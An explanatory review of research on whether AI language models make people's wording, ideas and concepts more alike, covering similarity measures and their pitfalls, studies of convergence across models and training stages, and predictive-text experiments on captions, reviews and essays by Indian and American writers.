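# Does thinking and writing through AI language models make people's concepts more alike?

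## What it would mean for a model to narrow human concepts

A small number of AI language models now help hundreds of millions of people to write, search and work out what they think. Researchers in psychology and computer science have asked whether this makes people more alike. They call the effect homogenization, meaning that what different people produce or think becomes more similar than it would be without the model. The weak version of the claim is that people who use the same assistant write similar sentences, and the strong version is that they come to sort the world into the same categories. It is easy to treat evidence for the weak version as support for the strong one.

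Suppose a hundred people in one town each used the same assistant to write a page on whether to close the main street to cars. Seventy pages might speak of "striking a balance", sixty might mention lost trade for the shops, and nearly all might weigh costs against benefits. The assistant may have made the pages more alike, but neighbours who had all read the same local newspaper might have written much the same without it. A reader also couldn't tell from the pages whether any of the writers now thinks about streets differently.

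The assistant in this example is a pretrained model, meaning that a company first trained it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This training produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Post-training, often on human ratings of the model's answers, then turns the base model into an assistant. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Similar items have embeddings that are close together, so "street" is near "road" and far from "custard". Researchers can compute an embedding for each of the hundred pages and measure how close together they are.

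### Wording, idea, framing, concept

Four different things could narrow in the town, and each can do so while the others stay as they were.

People's wording can become more alike while their arguments remain different. For example, every writer might use the phrase "vibrant community hub", but one means a market square and another means a row of shops with parking outside.

An idea is the point a writer makes. Ten people can make the same point in different words and from different angles. They might all argue that the shops would lose trade, one with a joke, another by complaining of injustice, and a third with figures.

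Framing is the angle from which someone presents a matter. People writing about a street might all write about money. Some might predict higher takings, others lower, and one resident might worry about house prices. Their ideas conflict, but nobody asks who has a right to the street. Any of them could discuss rights if a neighbour raised the subject, so they still have that category even though they didn't use it.

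A concept is a category a person thinks with. Suppose some residents of a town count bicycles as traffic and others count only motor vehicles. After a year of putting their questions to an AI assistant, they all count only motor vehicles. They may still disagree about a street closure as much as before, and their essays might not show the change, since everyone used the word "traffic" all along. Real groups do differ in their concepts. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) cite research on children in the United States which found that Menominee children often group animals by shared habitat and dependence on one another, while European-American children tend to group them by biological kind. For anyone who has to check an AI system, similarity in concepts matters more than similarity in wording or opinion,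 because a checker who sorts cases as the system does may miss the same faults.

Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that a text can have a rich vocabulary and still say only one thing. Diversity is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated context, and someone has to decide which differences count before measuring them.

### A set of texts is not a mind

Collective diversity is how much the items in a set differ from one another, so no single page can have it. If the assistant adds the same good paragraph about delivery vans to a hundred mediocre pages, each page improves, but the pages become more alike.

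Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The convergence paradox* that the terms used throughout this debate, such as "algorithmic monoculture", "outcome homogenization" and "loss of collective diversity", describe an aggregate rather than the state of any one person. The range of outputs can narrow while a given author feels, and perhaps is, as original as before. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data, which this distinction doesn't require.

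Texts can become more alike even when the people writing them haven't changed. If an AI assistant writes a third of each page, and that third is nearly the same every time, the pages will resemble each other more even if the writers' own two thirds vary as much as they always did. Something close to this happened in an experiment on argumentative essays in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), where the passages that people typed themselves stayed as varied as before. People could also come to share a concept without it showing in their texts, because they write about different subjects or use the old word for the new category.

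### Measuring sameness

Suppose four residents write one sentence each:

- Closing the street would hurt shops.
- Closing the street would help shops.
- Traders will lose customers.
- Children could walk safely.

The usual measure is average pairwise similarity. Take every possible pair (four sentences make six), score how similar its two members are, and average the scores. Padmakumar and He define it first for a single essay d among the n essays on a topic:

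hom(d) = [sum of sim(d, d′) over the other n − 1 essays d′] / (n − 1)

They then average this over all the essays. The result depends on sim, the scoring rule. One simple rule divides the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the number of distinct words that occur in either. The "hurt" and "help" sentences share five words out of seven, which gives 0.71.

Embeddings provide another rule. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but in a simplified example with two, a model might place the four sentences, in order, at (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The standard similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors. Since each vector has length one, the cosine is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For "hurt shops" and "lose customers", that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Their distance is one minus the similarity,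 or 0.04.

| Pair | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Same point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hurt shops / help shops | 0.71 | 0.80 | no, opposed |
| hurt shops / lose customers | 0 | 0.96 | yes |
| hurt shops / walk safely | 0 | 0.28 | no |
| help shops / lose customers | 0 | 0.60 | no |
| help shops / walk safely | 0 | 0.80 | no |
| lose customers / walk safely | 0 | 0 | no |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.57 | |

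The two opposed claims use nearly the same words, while the two sentences that make the same point share none. The invented embedding rates those two sentences as similar, but it also gives the opposed claims a high score because they are about the same subject.

A third measure is the share of points that are unique. The four sentences make three distinct points, so their share is three quarters. Padmakumar and He applied this to whole essays by having a language model summarize each one as about seven key points. They then merged points whose wording overlapped by more than a chosen amount and divided the number left by the original total. For essays that people had written alone, the share was 98% under a strict merging rule and 54% under a loose one, so the figure is useful only for comparing groups under the same rule.

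*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tested how well such scores match what a reader would call variety. Crowd workers wrote sets of replies to a question, varying the wording in every set but the content only when instructed to. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while another gave five versions of "not much". Counts of repeated word sequences did poorly at telling the two kinds of set apart. Neural-network scores of sentence similarity did better, and human raters did much better still.

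Text length also affects similarity scores. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first ten words, then to longer stretches of up to 150. The authors and topics stayed the same, but the average similarity under one widely used embedding model rose from 0.904 to 0.968. Random pairs of comments scored 0.92 under that model and 0.52 and 0.11 under two others, so a score of 0.6, for example, is almost meaningless on its own. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) similarly warns that a whole family of scores, including those that count repeated phrases, are not meaningfully comparable between texts of different lengths.

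These are not reasons to throw the literature out. When Liu and Shu rated 31 studies for exposure to the length problem, the risk lay mostly in comparisons over time and in embedding models that nobody had trained to compare sentences. Randomized experiments held up better. They re-measured the best known of these, on short stories written with and without AI ideas, and the rise in similarity survived under all three embedding models. (A common correction, subtracting the average embedding and rescaling what remains, reversed the result. They regard the correction as the culprit, because the AI-assisted stories sat closer to the average to begin with.)

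Whether a similarity score is high also depends on the baseline. Answers to unrelated questions have a typical similarity of about 0.11 under one popular embedding model, and almost any set of essays on a single question looks uniform by comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, worked out a fairer baseline by pairing language models' answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief who steals hours. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 can thus come from answering the same question in the same register.

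### The ruler comes from a model too

An embedding model is itself a pretrained model. It learned what counts as similar from text much like the assistant's training text, so a researcher who uses it to measure human diversity is using one pretrained model to measure the effects of others. Suppose two residents disagree about whether a closed street is a gift to pedestrians or the return of something they once owned, and few people have ever written that distinction down. If the embedding model represents both residents' pages identically, the score won't reflect the difference. The error could also run the other way, if the model makes fine distinctions among polished prose, which is plentiful in its training text, and coarse ones among everything else. A researcher can't tell the direction of the error from the score alone.

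The same circularity arises when a language model extracts key points or judges how alike two texts are. Schaeffer and colleagues call such judging circular when the texts come from models, because model judges prefer text that resembles their own. They add that no instrument for measuring similarity of meaning has been validated at the scale of current claims.

One partial remedy is to repeat the measurement with different methods. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) finds, in 13 languages, that two answers from the same model are more alike than two answers from different people. The researchers checked this by computing new embeddings for all 448,500 texts with two further models, one of which shares no lineage with any model tested, and then by counting shared four-character strings, which requires no embeddings. The models' answers were still more alike in every language on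 each measure, so it is hard to attribute the result to one embedding model. This does not fully remove the circularity, because the replacement embeddings also come from pretrained models and shared strings are evidence about wording only. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones.

The circularity of measuring with a language model is less of a problem in a randomized experiment, because the same model measures both groups and any difference between them still needs a cause. It is most harmful in studies of concepts, where the model may lack the distinctions a researcher wants to detect. In those studies, it is better to ask people directly.

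### How much people's concepts differ already

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten politicians. Each participant got one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs drawn from the other nine items, and chose which item in each pair was more similar to the target. For example, "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants answered every question twice. They also guessed how many people in a hundred would give the same answer as they did.

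Participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing, but agreement between different people averaged 50%. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar patterns of answers. The model adds a group only when the answers justify it, after accounting for how often people contradict themselves. With a hundred people per word, this produced 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, the researchers applied a formula from ecology for counting unseen species, and concluded that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people fall in the same group was between 14% and 70% for animals, depending on the word, and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

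A second experiment with 1,000 people used yes-or-no questions about features ("Is a finch smart?") and found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everybody agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful.

People were mostly unaware of this. Across most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. If an AI assistant makes people's wording more alike without changing their concepts, people may become even more confident that they mean the same thing.

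The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten animals and ten politicians, the participants were a fairly uniform group, and the number of groups depends on the noise level assumed in the model. People can also interpret "similar" differently without having different concepts. Someone who puts penguins with whales because both swim surely knows that penguins are birds, and steady answers within one sitting may reflect one reading of the question, which the person might drop next week. Likewise, people who answer the feature questions differently may disagree about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. These differences in interpretation could make the estimate too high, but most of the researchers' own caveats are reasons it could be too low, since more items or a more varied group of people would probably reveal more variants.

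In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate borderline cases from real differences in concept. They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces until the faces looked as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and had 684 others rate the results. As expected, raters disagreed more about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. So some of the variation that Marti and colleagues found is probably conceptual, though the exact count of variants is less certain than the finding that there are several.

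In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) put the finch questions to ten openly available models, which they prompted in different ways to imitate a population of separate people. The simulated populations mostly varied much less than human ones, and post-training on human or AI preferences reduced their variety further. So an assistant draws on a narrower range of concepts than its users do. Simulated populations can't show whether users adopt that narrower range.

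### The general thesis, and what to ask of each case

Sourati and colleagues' article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* is the fullest statement of the thesis that language models make people's writing and thinking more alike. They think that models learn the most frequent patterns in their training text and smooth over rare ones, and that post-training strengthens this tendency. Users then absorb at least some of the output into their own writing and reasoning, which becomes training text for later models. They see the effect in three areas: language, perspective and reasoning. Language corresponds roughly to wording, and perspective includes both ideas and framings. Reasoning is closest to concepts, because it covers the ways people solve problems, including how they group things.

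The article, which the journal labels "Opinion", synthesizes other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. These studies measure different things. In one, GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values a thousand times, and its answers varied less than people's do. In others, people who wrote with an assistant produced texts that were more alike. Only a few measured what people believed afterwards. The article acknowledges that some standardization helps people coordinate, and it lists the long-term effects of relying on models as an open question because nobody has yet followed users for long enough. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but its last step, from similar output to similar thinking, has the least evidence.

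In judging any particular case, it helps to ask whether wording, ideas or categories narrowed. A drop in unique phrases is evidence that wording narrowed, but it takes further evidence to show that ideas did, and more still to show that categories did.

Another question is whether the assistant changed only what people wrote or also how they think. The cleanest way to find out is an unaided test, which measures what people write or believe once the assistant is taken away. If the hundred residents then write as variously as they did before they used it, the assistant changed only their essays.

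Schaeffer and colleagues call homogeneity "a comparative property", and the answer can depend on the comparison chosen. The obvious comparison for the town is a hundred neighbours who wrote alone. A harder one is a hundred neighbours who all read the same newspaper article first. Any shared source makes people more alike, so the model would be a special concern only if it did so more than the article.

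## Different models asked the same open question

An assistant can make people's work more alike only if its suggestions vary less than the ideas they would have had without it. If every resident of the town received a different suggestion about the main street, their pages might become more varied. This section therefore looks at the models' own answers before turning to the people who use them. Those answers also show whether having the residents use ten different assistants instead of one would make their pages more varied.

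*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compared 22 models with 102 people on three tests that psychologists use to study creative thinking. One test asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word, such as "snow", and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind. The third asks for ten nouns as unrelated to one another as possible. The main comparison used only seven models, each from a different developer, because models from the same developer may share data and design.

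Wenger and Kenett joined each respondent's answers to a question into one string, computed its embedding, and measured the distance between every two respondents' embeddings. They also scored each respondent's originality, which is how far the words are in meaning from the prompt or from one another. The averages below come from an earlier version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025).

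| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Originality, models | Originality, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.696 |
| Word chains | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.603 | 0.637 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.753 |

A single model was about as original as a single person, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Both can be true because a model can score well by giving the same good list every time. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 beat the human average on a test that asks for a list of unrelated nouns, but its successor, GPT-4-turbo, put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists.

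Part of the gap came from the form of the answers. Models tended to write longer phrases than people, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the instructions until the lengths roughly matched. When they then kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap about half the original size but still large.

The researchers also told the models to be imaginative, and in the strongest version promised them $200 for the highest score. The distance between models on the unusual-uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two fifths of the gap with people. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised it to 0.492, so some of the gain may come simply from changing the instructions. The researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish, according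 to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, a news account of the study.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-evaluation

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered about 26,000 real requests to chatbots that had no single right answer. They picked 100 of them and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some even shared phrases. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

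The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models, they saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this example and two other results in September 2026. They collected 9,000 new answers from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models asked to write metaphors about time and eleven other topics. Jiang and colleagues also gave Schaeffer's team the original answers of 43 models.

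Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings of the new answers always found more than two groups, though they disagreed widely about how many. The original plot showed two clusters after reducing each embedding to two numbers, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80% of the new answers and 90% of the original ones. In the original answers, a thief came second at 4.5%, and weaving was one of many rare comparisons, at about 3%. Time was also a favourable topic for the claim, since a single model's metaphors varied less on it than on any of the other eleven topics.

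This corrects the description, but the models still hardly look varied. Answers that use one metaphor 90% of the time are arguably more uniform than answers split between two clusters. Some of the rare comparisons also came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the new answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85%.

The similarity scores partly held up. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the low scores of answers to unrelated requests, though a milder version of their paper calls this only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues used a fairer baseline, pairing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8, but the original pairs did so two to three times as often. So the models' answers are more alike than a shared question alone would make them, but two different ideas, such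 as a river and a thief, can still score 0.8. The newer models had not improved on this measure, with an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers to the same request.

Another of the original measurements is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that about eight different models had written them. The number would be one if the models shared no ideas, and about 22 if their answers were indistinguishable. No one knows what it would be for 25 truly different writers.

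Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might favour it heavily too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### One-word answers from 105 models

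In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to name a tree, a tool, a cheese and so on in one word. Each model answered 96 prompts eight times between July and October 2026. Because the answers are single words, a program can count the matches without embeddings, and length cannot distort the result.

Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When asked to "pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The one-word rule does not seem to be the cause of this similarity, because oak was just as dominant when Parikh dropped the rule. The exceptions were also alike. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time.

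For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American undergraduates, whom psychologists had asked around 2004 to list examples of each category. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the students' first answers. Oak was the first tree named by 31% of the students. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of them, but it appeared in 3 of the models' 828 answers. The main exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

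The comparison is inexact because the students wrote lists and each model gave one word. Students at American universities are also a narrow group, though a broader one would probably have varied more. Counting all eight of each model's tries might also distort the comparison, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer then got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. This is better evidence than the Hivemind scores that models' answers vary less than people's, although naming a tree is very different from thinking about a street.

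It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the unusual-uses test and the 100 everyday Hivemind requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between answers from different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Hivemind requests. They did not control for answer length, so some of the fall could be explained by newer models writing longer lists, if they do. In Parikh's census, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to the common answers, while several of the fifth-generation Claude models moved away from them. Parikh found no overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

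The facts a person learns from a chatbot matter more than a favourite tree. Parikh cites a University of Copenhagen study by Wright and colleagues, *Epistemic diversity and knowledge collapse in large language models* (2025), which found that the answers of all 27 models it tested covered a narrower range of claims about the world than a web search. This is a harder comparison because many people also share a search engine as a source. But people rarely read every result, so they may take in a much narrower range of claims than the search offers.

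### How training concentrates answers

Given the words "Time is a", a base model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next in the text, and the model predicts best when its probabilities match how often each word follows. If half of all writers continue with "river", 30% with "thief" and 20% with "rubber band", an ideal base model would produce the three in the same proportions, and a hundred samples from it would be as varied as sentences from a hundred writers.

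So next-word prediction need not make answers any more uniform than the training text, but it can make the same answers the most likely ones in models from different companies. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger attributes this to commercial models all having learned from the same data, "the entirety of the internet". Sampling can then remove some of the variety. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used a common setting that draws each word only from the most likely candidates that together hold 90% of the probability, which excludes the least likely words.

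Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but on a much narrower body of text. Its earlier training text came from novelists, children and people arguing in forums, while the fine-tuning answers are all written in the style of one helpful assistant.

Developers then often use human ratings. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

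new share of an answer ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model scores the river at 1.0 and the thief and the rubber band at 0.9. With β at 0.1, the river's share rises from 50% to 73%. With β at 0.05, it reaches 88%. A slight preference in the scores can thus become near unanimity in the answers. If all three scores were equal, the shares would stay at 50, 30 and 20, because nothing in the formula rewards variety.

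Different answers to an open question often deserve equal scores. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and found that many answers had similar average ratings, though individuals disagreed about which were better. Reward models agreed with people less on those answers than on the whole set. Some of that drop is statistical, because correlations tend to weaken when the items compared are nearly equal. But if a reward model scores two equally good metaphors differently, training will favour one even though it is no better than the other.

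### Where the favourites come from

Many researchers have blamed post-training for the lack of variety. Murthy and colleagues' work on the finch questions supports this view, as does an essay experiment comparing GPT-3 with its post-trained version, InstructGPT. But Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly reveals answers that the base model already favoured.

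They began with two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Answers to the Hivemind requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages, including the one that uses rankings of answers, made them only slightly more similar. So human ratings can't be the main cause of the similarity in these models, even if the formula allows it.

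Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the form "[topic] is a [something]" without mentioning the test topics. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics. Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison made up between 1% and 12%. When the added metaphor compared time to a sandwich, the model never repeated it and still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors about time.

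The last experiment used no fine-tuning. Base models given only "Here is a metaphor about time" completed it in varied ways, comparing time to a rubber band or a worm, for example. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its responses, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

This is good evidence that the favourites exist before post-training, but it doesn't settle where they came from. Recent base models were trained on web text containing a great deal of chatbot writing, and a cheerful opening may lead them to imitate it. Some favourites that seem to come from pretraining could therefore come from the post-training of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues raise a related possibility for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge. Their claim that fine-tuning cannot introduce a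 favourite is also too strong. Fine-tuning did establish an implausible metaphor for time after five to seven repetitions, and commercial training sets are far larger than theirs.

The census has evidence that models' common answers come from both pretraining and fine-tuning. Parikh checked how base models ranked the handful of most common answers in each category. The most common answer overall ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. But the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, and after supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common word, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, some of which include a made-up random-word tool that returned it more often than any other word.

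The favourites also don't simply follow word frequency. The top answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had named things in proportion to word frequency, the top answers' average share would have been 12% instead of 63%. Frequency in general text is only a rough guide to what people say when asked to name a tree, however. The most likely explanation is that pretraining supplies most of the favourites and post-training largely determines how often users see them.

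### Making models more varied

If that is right, the rarer answers are still in the model and a user or developer might be able to bring them out. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p, which its inventors designed to increase variety. With min-p, 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8, and they concluded that the remedy must include changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

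They reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. All five rewordings made the embeddings more spread out. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers too unclear to classify rose from 20% to around 40%. They did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

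Asking models for something unusual can also concentrate their answers on a few new choices. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly tested prompts meant to free models from obvious ideas. Individual ideas became more novel, but they stayed similar to one another and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

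Some of the uniformity depends on whether companies have their models write out reasoning before answering, as many recent models do. Parikh could turn this off for 25 of them. Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are given the other models' answers, in bits, where each extra bit means an answer half as common. Without the reasoning, the average rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits.

Training can do more. Li and colleagues, whom Parikh cites, have developed a method that rewards a model for diversity and quality together. The census shows how much training can matter in released models, because it includes two DeepSeek models, v3-0324 and v3.2, that descend from the same base model. The older one scored 1.61 bits and gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while the newer one scored 3.23 bits and did so in 7. Most of the difference came from how widely the newer model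 sampled, because the gap shrank to about half a bit when Parikh set the temperature to zero. More variety may also reduce accuracy. About a third of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4, the most unusual model in the census, were ones that no other model gave, but they included errors such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

All these experiments gave the models identical requests, and nobody had to use the answers. Residents writing about the main street would mention different details, such as a bakery or a bus stop, so the suggestions would differ. People also ignore suggestions, or take one and change half of it. If forty residents are offered a river as a metaphor for time, those in a hurry will probably use it, while someone who had already thought of comparing time to a pickpocket may keep that idea. Even those who use the river may think about time as they did before. How much of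 the models' similarity reaches people's writing depends on what they accept, which researchers can only learn by watching them write.

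## Predictive text in photo captions and in essays by Indian and American writers

Phone keyboards suggested words years before chatbots could write essays. Researchers mostly studied how these suggestions affected typing speed, often by having people copy a text, which can't show whether suggestions change what people choose to write. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, instead asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each on a phone. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always above the keyboard, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the system was confident. The model was small and trained only on photo captions, unlike the pretrained models behind today's assistants. It couldn't see the photographs, but it chose suggestions much as modern autocomplete does, by ranking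 the words most likely to come next.

### Captions and restaurant reviews

Arnold and colleagues counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter. They applied this rule to every caption, including those written with suggestions off. For example, if someone with suggestions off typed "a man swinging a bat" and the keyboard would have suggested "man" after "a", then "man" counted as predictable even though the writer never saw the suggestion. If the researchers had counted only the suggestions that people tapped, every caption written with suggestions off would have scored zero, and they could not have used the scores to compare word choice between the two conditions.

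Without suggestions, the average caption had 14.6 words, of which 7.9 were predictable and 6.7 were not. The table gives the changes from those figures, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change in words per caption | Suggestions always shown | Shown only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable words | −1.14 (−1.60 to −0.68) | −0.86 (−1.27 to −0.46) |
| Predictable words | +0.38 (−0.02 to +0.77) | −0.39 (−0.75 to −0.03) |
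| All words | −0.75 (−1.34 to −0.17) | −1.26 (−1.86 to −0.66) |

The clearest effect is that captions had about one fewer unpredictable word each. The evidence that people added predictable words is much weaker, because the interval for constant suggestions includes zero and the number of predictable words fell in the other condition.

Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. One is substitution, where a writer who might have typed "hitter" or "baseball player" sees "man" and taps it. The other is skipping, where a writer about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested and taps it, leaving out "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have suggested the word after next at least once. The unpredictable words most at risk of being skipped included "red", "white" and "small". Captions had about 0.3 fewer adjectives when suggestions were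 always on, which fits the skipping explanation, but the researchers thought of these analyses only after seeing the data.

A predictable caption can be specific. Of two captions for the same baseball photograph, the one that began "a baseball player with the number eight jersey" was 69% predictable, while the one that began "a man in a black shirt" was only 48% predictable. Predictability measures how closely a caption follows the captions the model learned from, and is a poor guide to how finely the writer categorizes what is in the picture. Everyone's suggestions came from the same model, so different people's captions probably became more alike, but Arnold and colleagues didn't compare them with one another.

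Two years earlier, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, the same three researchers, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, tested suggestions of whole phrases. They had 38 people each review four restaurants they had visited. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones. That difference was about three quarters of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating of the restaurant. Neither negative content nor the star ratings people gave after writing changed significantly.

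Nobody in that experiment wrote without suggestions, so it can't show whether the positive phrases increased praise or the negative ones reduced it. Even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average. Because people give far more good ratings than bad ones, the researchers had trained the model on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars, but its suggestions still leaned positive. Raters judged phrases suggested at the start of a sentence to be more positive than what the reviewer had actually written in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions had no clear lean. One participant said of the suggestions, "They definitely make my writing more generic, but I don't mind that."

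### Essays about food and festivals

Suggestions from a modern pretrained model can be longer, and they can reflect a culture other than the writer's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. A suggestion appeared in grey when the writer paused, and pressing Tab accepted it.

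On average, the Indian writers accepted 25% of the suggestions in each text and the Americans 19%. The model supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' finished texts and 42% in the Americans'.

The time saved doesn't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that the Americans benefited more from suggestions. Suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30%), and the difference between the two savings was not significant. Agarwal and colleagues base their conclusion on a different measure, a person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. The Americans scored higher on it, but they also wrote faster without suggestions, so their scores include speed that didn't come from the suggestions.

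The texts became more alike within each country, by a similar amount in both. The average embedding similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Text length is unlikely to explain this, because all groups wrote texts of similar length, and Liu and Shu rated no study with this kind of design and embedding model as at risk of that problem. The size of the rise is less certain than the published significance tests suggest, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote the texts.

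This rise in similarity could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans or the reverse. To find out, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. The assisted Indian texts moved towards ordinary American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the assisted American texts moved towards ordinary Indian writing by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the Indians had accepted more of the model's text, which could account for some of the difference between them. The data show a tendency "toward Western styles", but the result isn't settled.

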